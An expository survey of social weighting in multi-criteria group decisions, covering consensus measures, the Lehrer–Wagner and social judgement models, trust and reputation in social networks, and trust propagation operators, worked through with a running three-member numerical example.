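# Trust, reputation and social judgement schemes in multi-criteria group decisions

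## Group decisions over several criteria, and what counts as consensus

In multi-criteria group decision making, several people rank several options, judging each one on more than one criterion. A city choosing a bridge design, for example, has to weigh cost, safety and disruption, and it will usually ask engineers, accountants and residents, who see these things differently. The simplest way to combine their judgements into one ranking is to average them, giving everyone equal weight. Social weighting methods instead give people unequal influence, depending on whom the others trust, who has a good record, or whose opinion is close to the rest. Work on social weighting comes from computer science, operational research and social psychology, which have no common vocabulary. Below, a "member" is anyone whose judgements go into the result (also called an expert, decision maker or agent in the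 literature), and an "alternative" is any one of the options.

### One value per member

Applied work tends to start from a table of scores. In the UK Government's guide to multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) for civil servants, *Use of MCDA in options appraisal of economic cases*, analysts score each alternative on each criterion, check the scores with stakeholders, weight the criteria to rank the alternatives, and then vary the inputs to see whether the ranking holds. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* illustrates the method with a fictional crisis response and training centre. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, analysts have used MCDA most for environmental questions.

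The arithmetic behind the ranking is a weighted sum. Tundjungsari, Istiyanto and colleagues (2012), in *Achieving Consensus with Individual Centrality Approach*, compute member i's overall value for alternative a as

$$f_i(a)=\sum_{c} h_i(c)\,g_i(c,a)$$

where g is the member's score for the alternative on criterion c, and h is the criterion weight, meaning how much that criterion counts. The subscript on h matters, because members may differ about what is important as well as about how well an alternative does. Each member's criterion weights should add up to 1, and this is easy to get wrong. In the illustration that Tundjungsari and colleagues supply, one member's weights add up to 1 and another's to only 0.7. The second member could never give even a perfect project more than 0.7, so part of the apparent disagreement between the two is just bookkeeping.

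In the example used from here on, Ana, Ben and Chloe have to choose between alternatives X and Y on cost and safety. Scores run from 0 to 1 and higher is better, so a high cost score means a low cost. All three give each criterion a weight of 0.5. Ana's value for X is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40, and the other values are calculated in the same way.

| Member | X: cost | X: safety | X: overall | Y: cost | Y: safety | Y: overall |
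|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Ben | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| Chloe | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

With a weighted sum, a high score on one criterion makes up for a low score on another. Ana would give the same 0.40 to an alternative that scored 0.4 on both criteria. Anyone who thinks a bridge must meet a minimum level of safety, however cheap it is, also needs a cut-off for the safety score.

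### One value for the group

Plain aggregation combines the members' values by a fixed rule that uses no information about relations between the members. Two reasonable rules can still pick different winners. Under the mean, X gets (0.40 + 0.50 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.60 and Y gets 0.59, so X wins. Under the median, the middle of the three values, X gets 0.50 and Y gets 0.60, so Y wins by a much larger margin.

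The mean favours X because Chloe prefers X by 0.33, which outweighs Ana's preference for Y by 0.20 and Ben's by 0.10 combined. The median favours Y. It does not depend on how far the other scores are from the middle one, so Chloe's score for X could fall from 0.90 to 0.50 without changing it. A majority vote would also choose Y, two to one. Tundjungsari and colleagues consider voting less suitable for multi-criteria problems because ballots record rankings but not the scores behind them.

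X's win under the mean is also fragile. If the group changes the criterion weights to 0.6 for cost and 0.4 for safety, Y has the higher mean, at 0.581 to X's 0.573. The median favours Y whenever cost has any weight, but Y's score depends on the order of the steps. Taking the median on each criterion before weighting gives Y 0.57 instead of 0.60. The order makes no difference to the mean as long as all members use the same criterion weights.

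Neither rule uses any facts about Chloe. X probably deserves its lead if she is the only one of the three who has read the safety inspection, but probably doesn't if her brother's firm would build it. The case for social weighting rests on the hope that the group knows facts like these and can express them as numbers.

People left to themselves seem to follow neither rule exactly. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* recounts a 2007 study in which Yaniv and Milyavsky compared the final estimates of people who had received opinions from several advisers with the average, the median and other rules. It reports that the rule that best described people's estimates was to drop the opinions farthest from their own and average the rest. Ana would then drop Chloe's opinion and put X at 0.45, while Chloe would drop Ana's and put it at 0.70.

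### Putting a number on agreement

The consensus level is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how close the members' judgements are. A common way to get one is to take the distance between every pair of members, average the distances, and subtract the result from 1. For alternative a and n members,

$$CL(a)=1-\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|f_i(a)-f_j(a)\right|$$

On X, the pairwise distances are 0.10 (Ana and Ben), 0.50 (Ana and Chloe) and 0.40 (Ben and Chloe). Their mean is 0.33, so the consensus level is 0.67. On Y, the distances are 0, 0.03 and 0.03, so the consensus level is 0.98.

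With three members, the consensus level cannot fall below 0.33, which occurs when two members are at one end of the scale and one is at the other. X's 0.67 is therefore only halfway between the worst case and unanimity, and does not mean two-thirds agreement. In a large group split evenly between the two extremes, the level is still about 0.5. A high level also does not mean that an alternative is good, since three members who all gave Y 0.10 would have a consensus level of 1.

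Tundjungsari and colleagues use the largest distance instead of the average. This gives 0.50 for X and 0.97 for Y, and it means that a single outlier determines the result. They also measure the distance between two members over all the alternatives, as the square root of the average squared difference. For Ana and Chloe this is 0.35, the largest of the three distances, so the consensus level for the whole group is 0.65. In their example, the group sets the required level at 0.90 in advance, which allows a distance of 0.10.

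Other measures compare each member's ranking with the group's. Ana and Ben both put Y first and Chloe puts X first, so one member in three agrees with the group ranking if it comes from the mean, and two in three if it comes from the median. The measure of agreement therefore depends on the rule whose result it is supposed to check. *Group Decision Making*, a review of consensus measures by Cabrerizo, Pérez and colleagues, nonetheless considers comparing rankings useful because it works even when some members give scores and others give ordered lists. The review is less favourable to strict matching, which counts two judgements as agreeing only if they are identical. In the example, only one of the six comparisons passes that test (Ana and Ben on Y), although all three members are within 0.03 of each other on Y.

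Consensus once meant unanimity. Cabrerizo and colleagues credit the move away from that definition to a 1985 paper by Loewer and Laddaga, who pointed out that one can correctly speak of a consensus among biologists about natural selection when agreement is widespread. Kacprzyk and Fedrizzi then based measures of "soft" consensus on the statement "Most of the important individuals agree as to almost all relevant alternatives". The arithmetic for these measures comes from fuzzy set theory, in which a statement can be true to a degree.

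The degree of consensus depends on how "most" is defined and on whether it refers to members or pairs of members. Suppose a claim about "most" is completely false for shares up to 0.3 and completely true from 0.8, with its degree of truth rising linearly in between. Two of the three members prefer Y, a share of 0.67, so "most members prefer Y" is true to degree 0.73. But Kacprzyk and Fedrizzi count pairs of members, and only one of the three pairs ranks the alternatives the same way, so "most pairs agree" is true only to degree 0.07.

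Researchers define "soft" consensus measures differently. Tundjungsari and colleagues classify every measure on a scale from 0 to 1 as hard and reserve "soft" for measures expressed in words. Cabrerizo and colleagues also call a numerical measure soft if it takes partial agreement into account.

### Consensus and compromise

All of these measures compare judgements, but people ordinarily mean more by consensus than close judgements. Members who reach a consensus adopt the result as their own view, whereas in a compromise they accept the outcome because they accept the procedure, without changing their minds. Suppose the three agree to go by the median and choose Y. If Chloe goes along but still values X at 0.90, the group has a compromise, and the consensus level on X stays at 0.67. If the others convince her that X is worth 0.50 and she now prefers Y, the group has a consensus, and the level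 on X rises to 0.93.

The number tracks the difference only if members report what they think. If Chloe is tired and enters 0.50 to end the meeting, the result is the same as if she had changed her mind. *Group Decision-Making System with Sentiment Analysis of Discussion Chat and Fuzzy Consensus* (2025) partly addresses this problem by proposing a measure based on members' agreement with the outcome and their confidence in that agreement, whereas the usual systems measure only how similar the preferences are.

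Definitions in the field do not always distinguish consensus from compromise. Tundjungsari and colleagues quote one by Ness and Hoffman, under which a group has reached consensus when most members agree on a clear option, the few opponents think they had a reasonable chance to influence the choice, and everyone agrees to support it. The opponents are then compromising, since they agree to support an option they opposed.

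Members who only put up with a decision may reopen it later, and Cabrerizo and colleagues warn that people who feel a procedure ignored their opinions may reject its result. Consensus is more stable but harder to reach, because somebody has to change their mind. If Chloe was right about X, the group has also given up a correct judgement to reach it.

### Trust, reputation and closeness of opinion

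Ureña, Kou and colleagues (2019), in *A review on trust propagation and opinion dynamics in social networks*, adopt an earlier definition of trust as the extent to which one party is willing to depend on another in a given situation, with some feeling of security, even though things may turn out badly. In a group decision, this means one member's willingness to rely on another's judgement. Trust is defined for a pair of members and often expressed as a number from 0 to 1. It can be one-sided, so Ana may rely on Chloe without Chloe relying on Ana. It also depends on the situation, which usually gets too little attention. Ana might trust Ben about cost but not about safety, and a single number for the pair hides that difference.

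Reputation is a standing visible to the whole group, built from past conduct or from many members' ratings, such as a seller's public score on eBay. Ureña and colleagues distinguish trust from reputation by saying that trust rests on subjective, pairwise assessments and reputation on objective events such as transactions. But a reputation score usually uses somebody's rating of the transaction, which is also an opinion. Who can see and use the information is a more reliable distinction. Ana can trust Ben because of his good reputation or despite a bad one.

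The social judgement scheme, a model by the psychologist James Davis that Tundjungsari and colleagues date to 1996, approximates a group's judgement as a weighted average. A member's weight falls exponentially with distance from the other members' judgements, so the scheme needs neither trust nor reputation. On X, Ben's 0.50 lies between the other two, so he would get the most weight and Chloe the least, and the group value would drop below the plain mean of 0.60. Davis's model describes how groups arrive at a joint judgement. Analysts who use it to prescribe weights need a separate argument for doing so, because a member whose judgement is close to the others' is not necessarily right.

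Davis's social judgment scheme (SJS) is easily confused with two separate theories that are both called "social judgment theory" (SJT). The older is Muzafer Sherif's theory of attitude change, in which a listener compares a message with the position he or she already holds and tends to reject it if it falls too far away. The other is Kenneth Hammond's. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe it as a framework for studying how people weigh fallible cues, as a clinician weighs test results when judging a patient. Hammond (1995), in *Origin of the Term "Social Judgment Theory"*, recalled that a colleague had accused him of usurping Sherif's name and was probably correct, "tho' no harm seems to have come from this mistake". But a careless literature search will mix up all three, because their names are so similar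 and Sherif and Davis both work with distances between opinions.

Hammond's theory applies to group decisions in one respect, the criterion weights. Dhami and Mumpower describe "false agreement", in which two people weigh the cues differently but reach similar judgements because the cues are correlated. This could happen in the example. Ana gives Y 0.6 on both cost and safety, so her overall value would be 0.60 whatever criterion weights she held. Neither that value nor a consensus level of 0.98 on Y would show whether she cares about safety at all.

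### The four stages

Ureña and colleagues divide a group decision into four stages. Members first state their judgements. An analyst or a program combines these, then calculates how close they are to each other. If they are not as close as the group requires, some or all members receive personal advice meant to bring their opinions closer, and the cycle starts again.

Sources differ on whether the alternatives should be ranked before or after consensus is measured. *Group Decision-Making System with Sentiment Analysis of Discussion Chat and Fuzzy Consensus* lists ranking first. *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods* (2026) places it after members' evaluations have moved close enough to a collective one for the consensus level to pass a threshold. Ranking later looks safer, because a member who already knows that one alternative is narrowly ahead has a reason to skew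 a revised score.

When the process stops also depends on where the group measures agreement. With a threshold of 0.80, the process in the example can stop if the consensus level is averaged over the two alternatives, which gives 0.82, although X on its own would fail at 0.67. If the group uses the largest distance between members over both alternatives, the level is 0.65 and the process has to continue. Cabrerizo and colleagues recommend measuring at several levels, down to single alternatives, because this shows the group where its members disagree. Here they disagree because of Chloe's view of X. She scores it 0.8 on cost, while the others give it 0.2 and 0.4, and 1.0 on safety, while the others both give it 0.6.

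In the earlier models, a human moderator would discuss this with Chloe. Cabrerizo and colleagues report a shift to automatic rules, partly because a moderator may introduce their own opinions. Automatic rules do not remove that problem entirely, since the programmer has to choose the distance and the threshold.

Trust can be used at three of the four stages. When a member leaves a judgement blank, an analyst can estimate it from the judgements of people that member trusts. When the group combines its judgements, trust can determine the member weights, meaning how much each person's judgement counts in the result. In the feedback stage, trust can determine whose opinion Chloe hears when the program prompts her to reconsider X.

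## What social weighting is for, and what research has covered

Whether a group should use trust for any of these purposes depends on what its members disagree about. If Ana and Chloe differ over what X will cost, they disagree about a fact, and the final bill will show who was closer. If they differ over whether safety matters more than cost, they disagree about values, and there may be no correct answer. The group then has to look for an answer that its members can accept as fair. A weighting rule that suits finding a correct answer can be quite wrong for finding a fair one, and vice versa.

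### Right decisions and happy decision-makers

In *Right decisions or happy decision-makers?*, Steele, Regan and colleagues (2007) ask what should count as a good result of a group decision. The right decision may please nobody or require knowledge that nobody in the group has, and a popular decision can be wrong. They look for conditions under which a decision is right and the members are happy with it.

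Their answer relies on a model by the philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner. Each member states how much weight every member's judgement deserves. The group then repeatedly averages its judgements using those weights until everyone holds the same one. Steele and colleagues argue that the result should make every expert happy, because the group's choice is effectively each person's own choice. Ana, for example, has little ground for complaint, because the calculation uses the weights she gave to Ben and Chloe.

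That makes members happy with the decision, but for it to be right as well, the weight has to go to people who know the answer. If Ana and Ben defer to Chloe because she sounds confident, all three may end up content with a bad cost estimate. The decision is both right and satisfying when members' respect for one another matches their competence and they are willing to let that respect change their minds.

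Steele and colleagues apply the model to conservation biology, where a species' risk of extinction is a factual question but much else concerns the interests of stakeholders. They warn against requiring consensus on questions that have no factual answer. For such decisions they prefer other methods from social choice theory, which studies voting rules and similar procedures.

Five years later Mark Colyvan, one of the four, co-wrote a paper that took nearly the opposite view. In *Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect*, Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan (2012) conclude that the Lehrer–Wagner model has serious problems with factual disagreements and does much better with disagreements about values.

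They grant that the model has some merit on questions of fact. Lehrer argued that refusing to average is dogmatic because it amounts to giving everyone else a weight of zero. It is also odd for Ana to say that X will cost £10 million while adding that Ben, whom she trusts on costs, puts it at £40 million. She should revise her estimate or her trust in Ben, but the model only ever changes the estimate.

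The deeper problem is that the model does not define what the weights mean. Suppose Ana and Ben respect each other equally. The ordinary average of their estimates is £25 million, and the geometric average (the square root of the product) is £20 million. Equal respect gives no reason to prefer either. Repeating the process is also hard to defend. Once Ana has taken Ben's estimate into account, she learns in the next round only that Ben has changed his estimate, which gives her no new information about the bridge. Further rounds count the same evidence again and give more influence to whoever changes their estimate least.

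Martini and colleagues also cite Roger Cooke's 1991 work on expert judgement for the finding that perceived expertise usually does not correlate positively with performance. This is the most serious objection to using trust in practice, because it would still apply even if philosophers answered all the others.

On questions of value, the same weights are easier to interpret, because they can express how much one member cares about satisfying another. Hosts who take a visiting speaker to dinner reasonably give her extra say over the evening, even if she knows nothing about the local restaurants. Nobody needs to show that the average is accurate, because there is no correct answer to compare it with. Repeating the averaging also makes sense, since members still want to agree after one round. If a friend keeps holding out for Thai food, the others learn that she cares about it more than they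 do.

This argument is convincing for a dinner but much less so for a planning committee. People also hold out because they don't care what others want, and Martini and colleagues think this makes no difference to whether the procedure is rational. A resident who will live next to the bridge might reasonably object if a contractor gained influence just by refusing to change position. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because the 2007 warning is about imposing consensus, whereas the 2012 defence assumes members who already want to agree. That assumption usually holds for friends choosing a restaurant, but often not for people with opposed interests in a public project.

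Political theory gives another reason to be careful with social weighting. Dryzek (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism*, traces the appeal of consensus to Rousseau's idea that people stay free under a collective decision if it contains only what they want. Deliberative democrats came to judge legitimacy by whether those subject to a decision have the right or capacity to take part in making it. A resident has that right even if nobody on the committee trusts her judgement.

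### Separating the facts from the values

A multi-criteria decision nearly always involves disagreement about both facts and values, but its structure helps to separate them. The scores are mostly about facts, such as what X will cost and how well it will withstand a flood, while the criterion weights are mostly about values. The separation is not perfect, because somebody has to decide how many pounds a score of 0.4 represents.

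A single weight per member ignores this division, and it also ignores differences in what members know. Suppose that Chloe knows most about safety and Ben about cost, and that the expert always gets a member weight of 0.6 and the other two get 0.2 each. With the scores from the earlier example, and each criterion still counting for half, the results are:

| Who gets the weight of 0.6 | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
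| Chloe, on both criteria | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Ben, on both criteria | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Ben on cost, Chloe on safety | 0.64 | 0.57 |

If Chloe gets the extra weight on every criterion, her optimistic view of X's cost counts for more, along with her knowledge of safety, and X's group score for cost rises to 0.60. If Ben gets the extra weight on cost instead, the score is 0.44. X still wins in the last row, but by about half the margin.

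None of this is a reason to give Chloe more say over the criterion weights. Suppose she thinks safety should count for 0.8 and the others think 0.5. With equal member weights, the group's weight for safety is 0.60. If the group uses her member weight of 0.6 here too, the result rises to 0.68, and the group has treated her knowledge of inspection reports as authority over how much money a safer bridge is worth.

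### Choosing between trust, record, closeness and equal weights

On factual questions, a member's record is the most direct guide to their accuracy, provided that it comes from similar questions and somebody has checked the answers. Trust can substitute for a record, but it works reasonably well only if members have seen enough of each other's work. Closeness of opinion is weaker evidence. A judgement near the middle of the group is probably good if the members' errors are independent and scatter evenly around the truth, but if the members all used the same outdated price list, their judgements will be close together and still wrong.

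Value judgements have no correct answers to score members against, so a good record at forecasting costs has no bearing on how much a member's preferences should count. Trust can work as a proxy vote, as when Ana hands her say to Ben because she expects him to look after her interests. She is entitled to make that transfer, but a program that infers it from her position in a social network makes it without her permission.

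Closeness can also reflect shared values. Martini and colleagues suggest reading a weight as the degree to which one member shares another's values, and mention a 2006 formula by Regan and colleagues that calculates weights from distances. But weighting by closeness across the whole group reduces the influence of anyone with unusual needs, such as the only wheelchair user on a panel. *Large Scale Group Decision Making* (García-Zamora and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point about big groups, where coalitions can drown out equally valid minority opinions.

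Equal weights are the better default for judgements about values when members have equal stakes in the outcome. If members represent other people, their weights should depend on whom they represent, so delegates from districts of the same size get the same weight, and one from a larger district might get more. Trust between members does not change their stakes or whom they represent.

On facts, the case for equal weights is lack of evidence about competence, and a small calculation shows how much evidence a group needs. Suppose that members' errors are independent and average out to zero. The variance of the group's estimate, which measures how far it tends to stray from the truth, is

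$$V=\sum_i w_i^2\,\sigma_i^2$$

where w is a member's weight and σ² is the variance of that member's own errors. Let σ² be 1 for Ana and Ben and 0.25 for Chloe, who is much more accurate. Equal weights give V = 0.25. The best possible weights, two-thirds for Chloe and one-sixth for each of the others, reduce it to 0.17. But if the analyst gives the two-thirds to Ana by mistake, V rises to 0.48.

The wrong choice loses nearly three times as much as the right choice gains, so the analyst would have to identify Chloe correctly more than 73% of the time to do better on average than with equal weights. Milder weights would reduce both the risk and the gain. Martini and colleagues cite a 2010 model by Hartmann and Sprenger that derives weights by minimising variance in this way. Its weights have a definite meaning, which the Lehrer–Wagner weights lack, but to use the model an analyst needs to know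 how accurate each member is.

### Was social weighting neglected?

Tundjungsari and colleagues concluded in 2012 that little research on group decisions had used trust, reputation or the social judgement scheme. Their table of 18 consensus methods supports this for the methods it covers. One method, published by Rigopoulos and colleagues in 2007, uses the social judgement scheme, and no entry mentions trust or reputation. But the table marks 15 of the 18 as having weights for decision makers, so methods commonly weighted members but rarely derived the weights from relations between them.

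The sample is a weak basis for a claim about the whole field because all 18 methods date from 2002 to 2009 and Tundjungsari and colleagues give no search procedure. They are also a little careless with the literature. They say a 2002 handbook chapter reported successful tests of the social judgement scheme, but one of the four studies they list as the chapter's evidence appeared in 2007.

The idea that members should set each other's weights is much older than their sample. The psychologist John French published a mathematical model of power relations in groups in 1956 to describe how influence works. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot turned much the same mathematics into advice on how a group should pool its beliefs. Martini and colleagues note that DeGroot concentrated on the mathematical properties and left the philosophical justification to Lehrer and Wagner, whose book came out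 in 1981. In 1979 Samuel Bodily proposed a delegation process for combining members' utility functions, in which each member passes weight to the others.

These ideas had reached multi-criteria methods by the 1990s. Ramanathan and Ganesh (1994), in *Group preference aggregation methods employed in AHP*, proposed deriving weights from the members' opinions of one another. AHP, the analytic hierarchy process, asks people to compare criteria and alternatives in pairs. Tundjungsari and colleagues call it the most popular multi-criteria method, but their 18 references do not include the 1994 paper, which has 115 citations on the economics index EconPapers.

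The 2012 claim is easier to defend if it is about trust networks and reputation scores, which came out of computer science. Ureña and colleagues list 16 works on trust and reputation published since 2000. Eleven deal with uses such as online shops, file sharing and web services. The other five deal with group decisions, and the earliest of them dates from 2015.

### Social network group decision making since 2015

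The newer work is called "social network group decision making". The network shows who trusts or influences whom, sometimes with a number for the strength of each link. The starting date is approximate because *Consensus reaching in social network group decision making* (Dong, Zha and colleagues, 2018) includes a 2013 model by Alonso and colleagues among those that base members' weights on trust.

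Dong and colleagues divide the field into two branches. In the trust branch, a moderator or program runs the process and uses trust at the stages described earlier. The other branch studies how opinions change as members influence one another, without anyone directing each step. In a well-known model of this type, by Hegselmann and Krause (2002), members listen only to people whose opinions are close to theirs. Opinions may settle on a single value or split into two or more camps.

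If the members split, the analyst can use what the literature calls opinion management. One technique is to add a link to the network. Another uses "informed" members who pretend to agree with the others to draw them gradually towards a chosen opinion. A group treated this way could reach a consensus level of 1 without serving either of the aims that Steele and colleagues distinguish, because the answer might be false and members would probably be unhappy if they found out how they came to agree on it.

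Research on decisions by large groups grew quickly. García-Zamora and colleagues reviewed 87 papers found up to April 2021, most of which had appeared since 2018. Only some of these papers use trust, so these numbers don't measure growth in trust models specifically.

Later work has addressed some of the early criticisms. Dong and colleagues objected that trust models kept trust fixed throughout the process. *Social network group decision-making model considering interactions between trust relationships* (Ma and Wu, 2024) lets trust and opinions influence each other. *Interactive dynamic trust network for consensus reaching* updates trust according to how members revise their judgements, and finds that trust raises the consensus level substantially, but only up to a limit. *A Trust Risk Dynamic Management Mechanism Based on Third-Party Monitoring*, by Li, Xu and colleagues, treats both missing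 trust and blind trust as risks to the decision. Researchers have also studied strategic manipulation, and *Fuzzy Information Evolution with Three-Way Decision in Social Network Group Decision-Making* (2025) cites work on it.

Some of this work gives little attention to competence. Wen, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Formulating opinion dynamics from belief formation, diffusion and updating*, combine multi-criteria choice and opinion change in one framework, where a person's influence depends on two characteristics, position in the network and similarity of belief. Their example of a well-placed person is a celebrity with many followers. This describes online influence fairly well, but having many followers is a poor reason to give someone more weight on a question of fact.

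Trust data are also hard to get, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge. Song and Barber (2026), in *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks*, describe a shift over the past decade towards using machine learning to estimate trust from people's behaviour and connections. This may solve the shortage of data for large groups, but it does not show whether a member would agree with the estimate.

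### How researchers have tested the methods

Dong and colleagues found that most studies in both branches concentrate on theory and method, and few use real data or tackle practical problems. García-Zamora and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about research on large groups. They excluded papers whose examples had fewer than about 20 members, yet the vast majority of the remaining papers still used examples with 50 or fewer. Among the main real-world applications they list, including choosing earthquake shelters and managing water in Sichuan, the largest group has 52 members.

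Most of the 87 papers compare a new model with older ones in simulations. The measures vary and include the final ranking, the consensus level, the number of rounds and the cost of changing people's opinions. None of these measures compares the decision with the truth, so a model could do well on all of them and still lead the group to the wrong answer.

Other research traditions have tested their methods differently. The table gives selected examples for each source of weight, so the number of entries does not measure how common each kind of test is.

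| Source of weight | Main works | Kind of decision | Kind of validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' ratings of one another | French 1956, DeGroot 1974, Bodily 1979, Lehrer and Wagner 1981, Ramanathan and Ganesh | Estimates, beliefs and preferences | Mainly proofs and philosophical argument |
| Trust in a network | *Interactive dynamic trust network for consensus reaching* | Decisions by large groups | Simulation |
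| Reputation, combined with closeness to a leader | Tundjungsari and colleagues | Ranking five community projects | Invented example with three members |
| Record on scored questions | Cooke 1991 | Estimates of unknown quantities | Known true answers |
| Closeness of opinion | Davis and colleagues 1997, Hulbert and colleagues 1999 | Damages in mock civil trials | Real participants |
| Closeness of opinion | Hegselmann and Krause 2002 | Opinions in general | Proofs and simulation |

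Some applied examples do not involve people who had a decision to make. Gai, Cao and Chiclana (2022), in *Consensus-trust Driven Bidirectional Feedback Mechanism for Improving Consensus*, demonstrate their trust model on the choice of a blockchain platform for a supply chain. Such an example can show that the calculations work on a realistic problem. Researchers would have to follow up on how the platforms performed to show that the group chose a better one than it would have by averaging.

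The mock-jury studies use real participants, but they test whether the social judgement scheme predicts a group's decision. Damages have no known correct amount, so an accurate prediction doesn't show that the award was right. Cooke's approach is the only one in the table that scores members against known answers, and it needs no information about trust.

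## Collecting statements of trust and filling the gaps

A group that wants to use trust must first find out who trusts whom. Trust can be one-sided, so a group of n members has n(n − 1) pairs to ask about, which is six for Ana, Ben and Chloe and 380 for a group of 20. Some members will not know each other well enough to answer, so the analyst must decide how to handle the missing answers.

### Forms of answer

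The easiest question to ask Ana is whether she trusts Ben, yes or no. She can answer in seconds, but a yes could mean strong or mild trust. Wu, Xiong and Chiclana point out in *Uninorm trust propagation and aggregation methods for group decision making* that people think in degrees and trust someone "very much" or "more or less".

A number from 0 to 1 records the degree of trust, but each member has to invent a scale, so one person's 0.7 may be another's 0.9. Default answers can also distort the numbers. *Operators for Propagating Trust and their Evaluation in Social Networks* (Hang, Wang and Singh, 2008) uses ratings from FilmTrust, a small network of film fans, and from users of the encryption software PGP. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ratings averaged about 0.7 in FilmTrust and close to 1 in PGP. The default in PGP is 1, so many of its ratings probably show only that users didn't change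 the setting.

Members can express trust more easily in words such as "high", and Wu, Dai and colleagues (2017) built a group decision model on trust expressed this way. But the analyst then has to turn the words into numbers, which is difficult. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A novel incomplete hesitant fuzzy information supplement and clustering method*, adopt a conversion table for ratings in which "medium high" runs from 0.60 to 0.85 and "high" from 0.75 to 0.95, so a value of 0.80 could be either. Members can set the range themselves by giving an interval instead.

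None of these forms records distrust separately. Guha, Kumar and colleagues (2004), in *Propagation of Trust and Distrust*, asked whether a trust score of 0 means distrust or no opinion. A pair (trust, distrust) separates the two cases, since complete distrust is (0, 1) and complete ignorance is (0, 0). A sum below 1 means the member lacks information, and a sum above 1 means the information conflicts. Ben might give Chloe (0.8, 0.6) because she has read the safety inspection but her brother's firm would build X.

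In *Trust Based Consensus Model for Social Network*, Wu, Chiclana and Herrera-Viedma summarise a pair by its trust score, t − d, and its knowledge deficit, |1 − t − d|. For Chloe these are 0.2 and 0.4. A near-stranger with (0.4, 0.2) gets the same two numbers, so the summary can't distinguish ignorance from conflict, and that distinction was the reason for collecting pairs.

The table shows how many entries each member of a 20-person group would have to make to describe the other 19 on two subjects, such as cost and safety. The last form comes from *Twofold Personalized Feedback Mechanism for Social Network Consensus* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2020).

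| Form | Example | Entries per member | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Yes | 38 | No degrees of trust |
| Number | 0.8 | 38 | Members use the scale differently |
| Word | "High" | 38 | The analyst decides what the word is worth |
| Interval | 0.6 to 0.8 | 76 | Distrust and ignorance are hard to tell apart |
| Pair | (0.8, 0.1) | 76 | Members have to put distrust in writing |
| Pair of intervals | 0.6 to 0.8, 0.2 to 0.3 | 152 | Few people will fill it in carefully |

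A single number with an "I don't know" option is probably enough for most groups. It separates ignorance from distrust with little extra effort, although it cannot express conflict.

### Trust in what?

Hang and colleagues give the example of Alice, who trusts Bob as an IT specialist, while Bob trusts Charlie as a plumber. Alice has no particular reason to trust Charlie as a plumber, because she doesn't know whether Bob can judge plumbers. *Trust Networks on the Semantic Web* describes ratings that users can limit to a subject, so they can rate the same person differently on different subjects. In a multi-criteria decision, the obvious subjects are the criteria, at least those that involve facts.

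The example also shows that trusting Ben's estimates is different from trusting his opinion of other people's estimates. He could be very good at costing bridges and still be misled by a confident colleague. Hang and colleagues assume that one number covers both kinds of trust, partly because their data don't separate them. An analyst can use a questionnaire to measure them separately, and should do so if they plan to fill gaps, since most methods for filling gaps rely on members' opinions of one another.

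### Estimating trust along a chain

Suppose that Dana joins the group. Ana has never worked with her, but Ana trusts Ben 0.8 and Ben trusts Dana 0.7. Trust propagation estimates Ana's missing trust in Dana from these two values. One rule multiplies them, which gives 0.56. Another takes the minimum, on the principle that a chain is as strong as its weakest link, and gives 0.70. A third uses the cross-ratio uninorm,

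$$U(x,y)=\frac{xy}{xy+(1-x)(1-y)}$$

which gives 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.90. Ana would then trust Dana, whom she has never met, more than she trusts Ben and more than Ben trusts Dana.

| Trust values along the chain | Product | Minimum | Uninorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.8, 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.8, 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| 0.4, 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
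| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.996 |

The uninorm has a neutral point at 0.5. Two values above it reinforce each other, two values below it push the result further down, and one value on each side gives a result between the two. In the second row, Ben is neutral about Dana, but Ana's resulting trust in her is still 0.8. In the last row, Ana almost completely trusts somebody four steps away.

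### Should trust grow along a chain?

Wu and colleagues, who proposed the uninorm for this purpose in 2016, argue that trust and distrust depend on each other, so a single operator should handle both, whereas an earlier method used separate ones. For a chain of two pairs, their estimate is (U(t₁, t₂), U(t₁, d₂)), so Ana's distrust of Dana is calculated from her trust in Ben and his distrust of Dana. They also want Ben's view to pass on unchanged when Ana trusts him fully, and they want to preserve conflicting information, which appears as a pair that sums to more than 1. From the conflicting pairs (0.55, 0.50) and (0.52, 0.51), the uninorm gives (0.57, 0.56), which still shows conflict. The product gives (0.286, 0.281), whose sum is well below 1 and suggests ignorance. Ureña and colleagues add that malicious users could exploit the older operators because their bias towards low or high values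 is predictable.

These reasons favour the uninorm less than they seem to. The product can also propagate trust and distrust together, as (t₁t₂, t₁d₂), and it passes on Ben's view unchanged if Ana trusts him fully. The uninorm preserves conflict but also creates it. If Ana gives Ben (0.8, 0.2) and Ben gives Dana (0.7, 0.3), neither pair contains any conflict, yet the uninorm estimate is (0.90, 0.63). The product gives (0.56, 0.24), which leaves 0.20 for ignorance, the amount by which Ana's trust in Ben falls short of 1.

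The formula is sound for combining two independent pieces of evidence about the same thing when there was no reason to lean either way beforehand. It multiplies odds, so 4 to 1 (0.8) and 7 to 3 (0.7) become 28 to 3 (0.90). Wu and colleagues mention that PROSPECTOR, an expert system, used it. If Ben and Chloe had each worked with Dana and vouched for her separately, Ana could reasonably trust her more than either of them does. The formula doesn't suit a chain, because Ana's 0.8 is about Ben and only Ben's 0.7 is about Dana.

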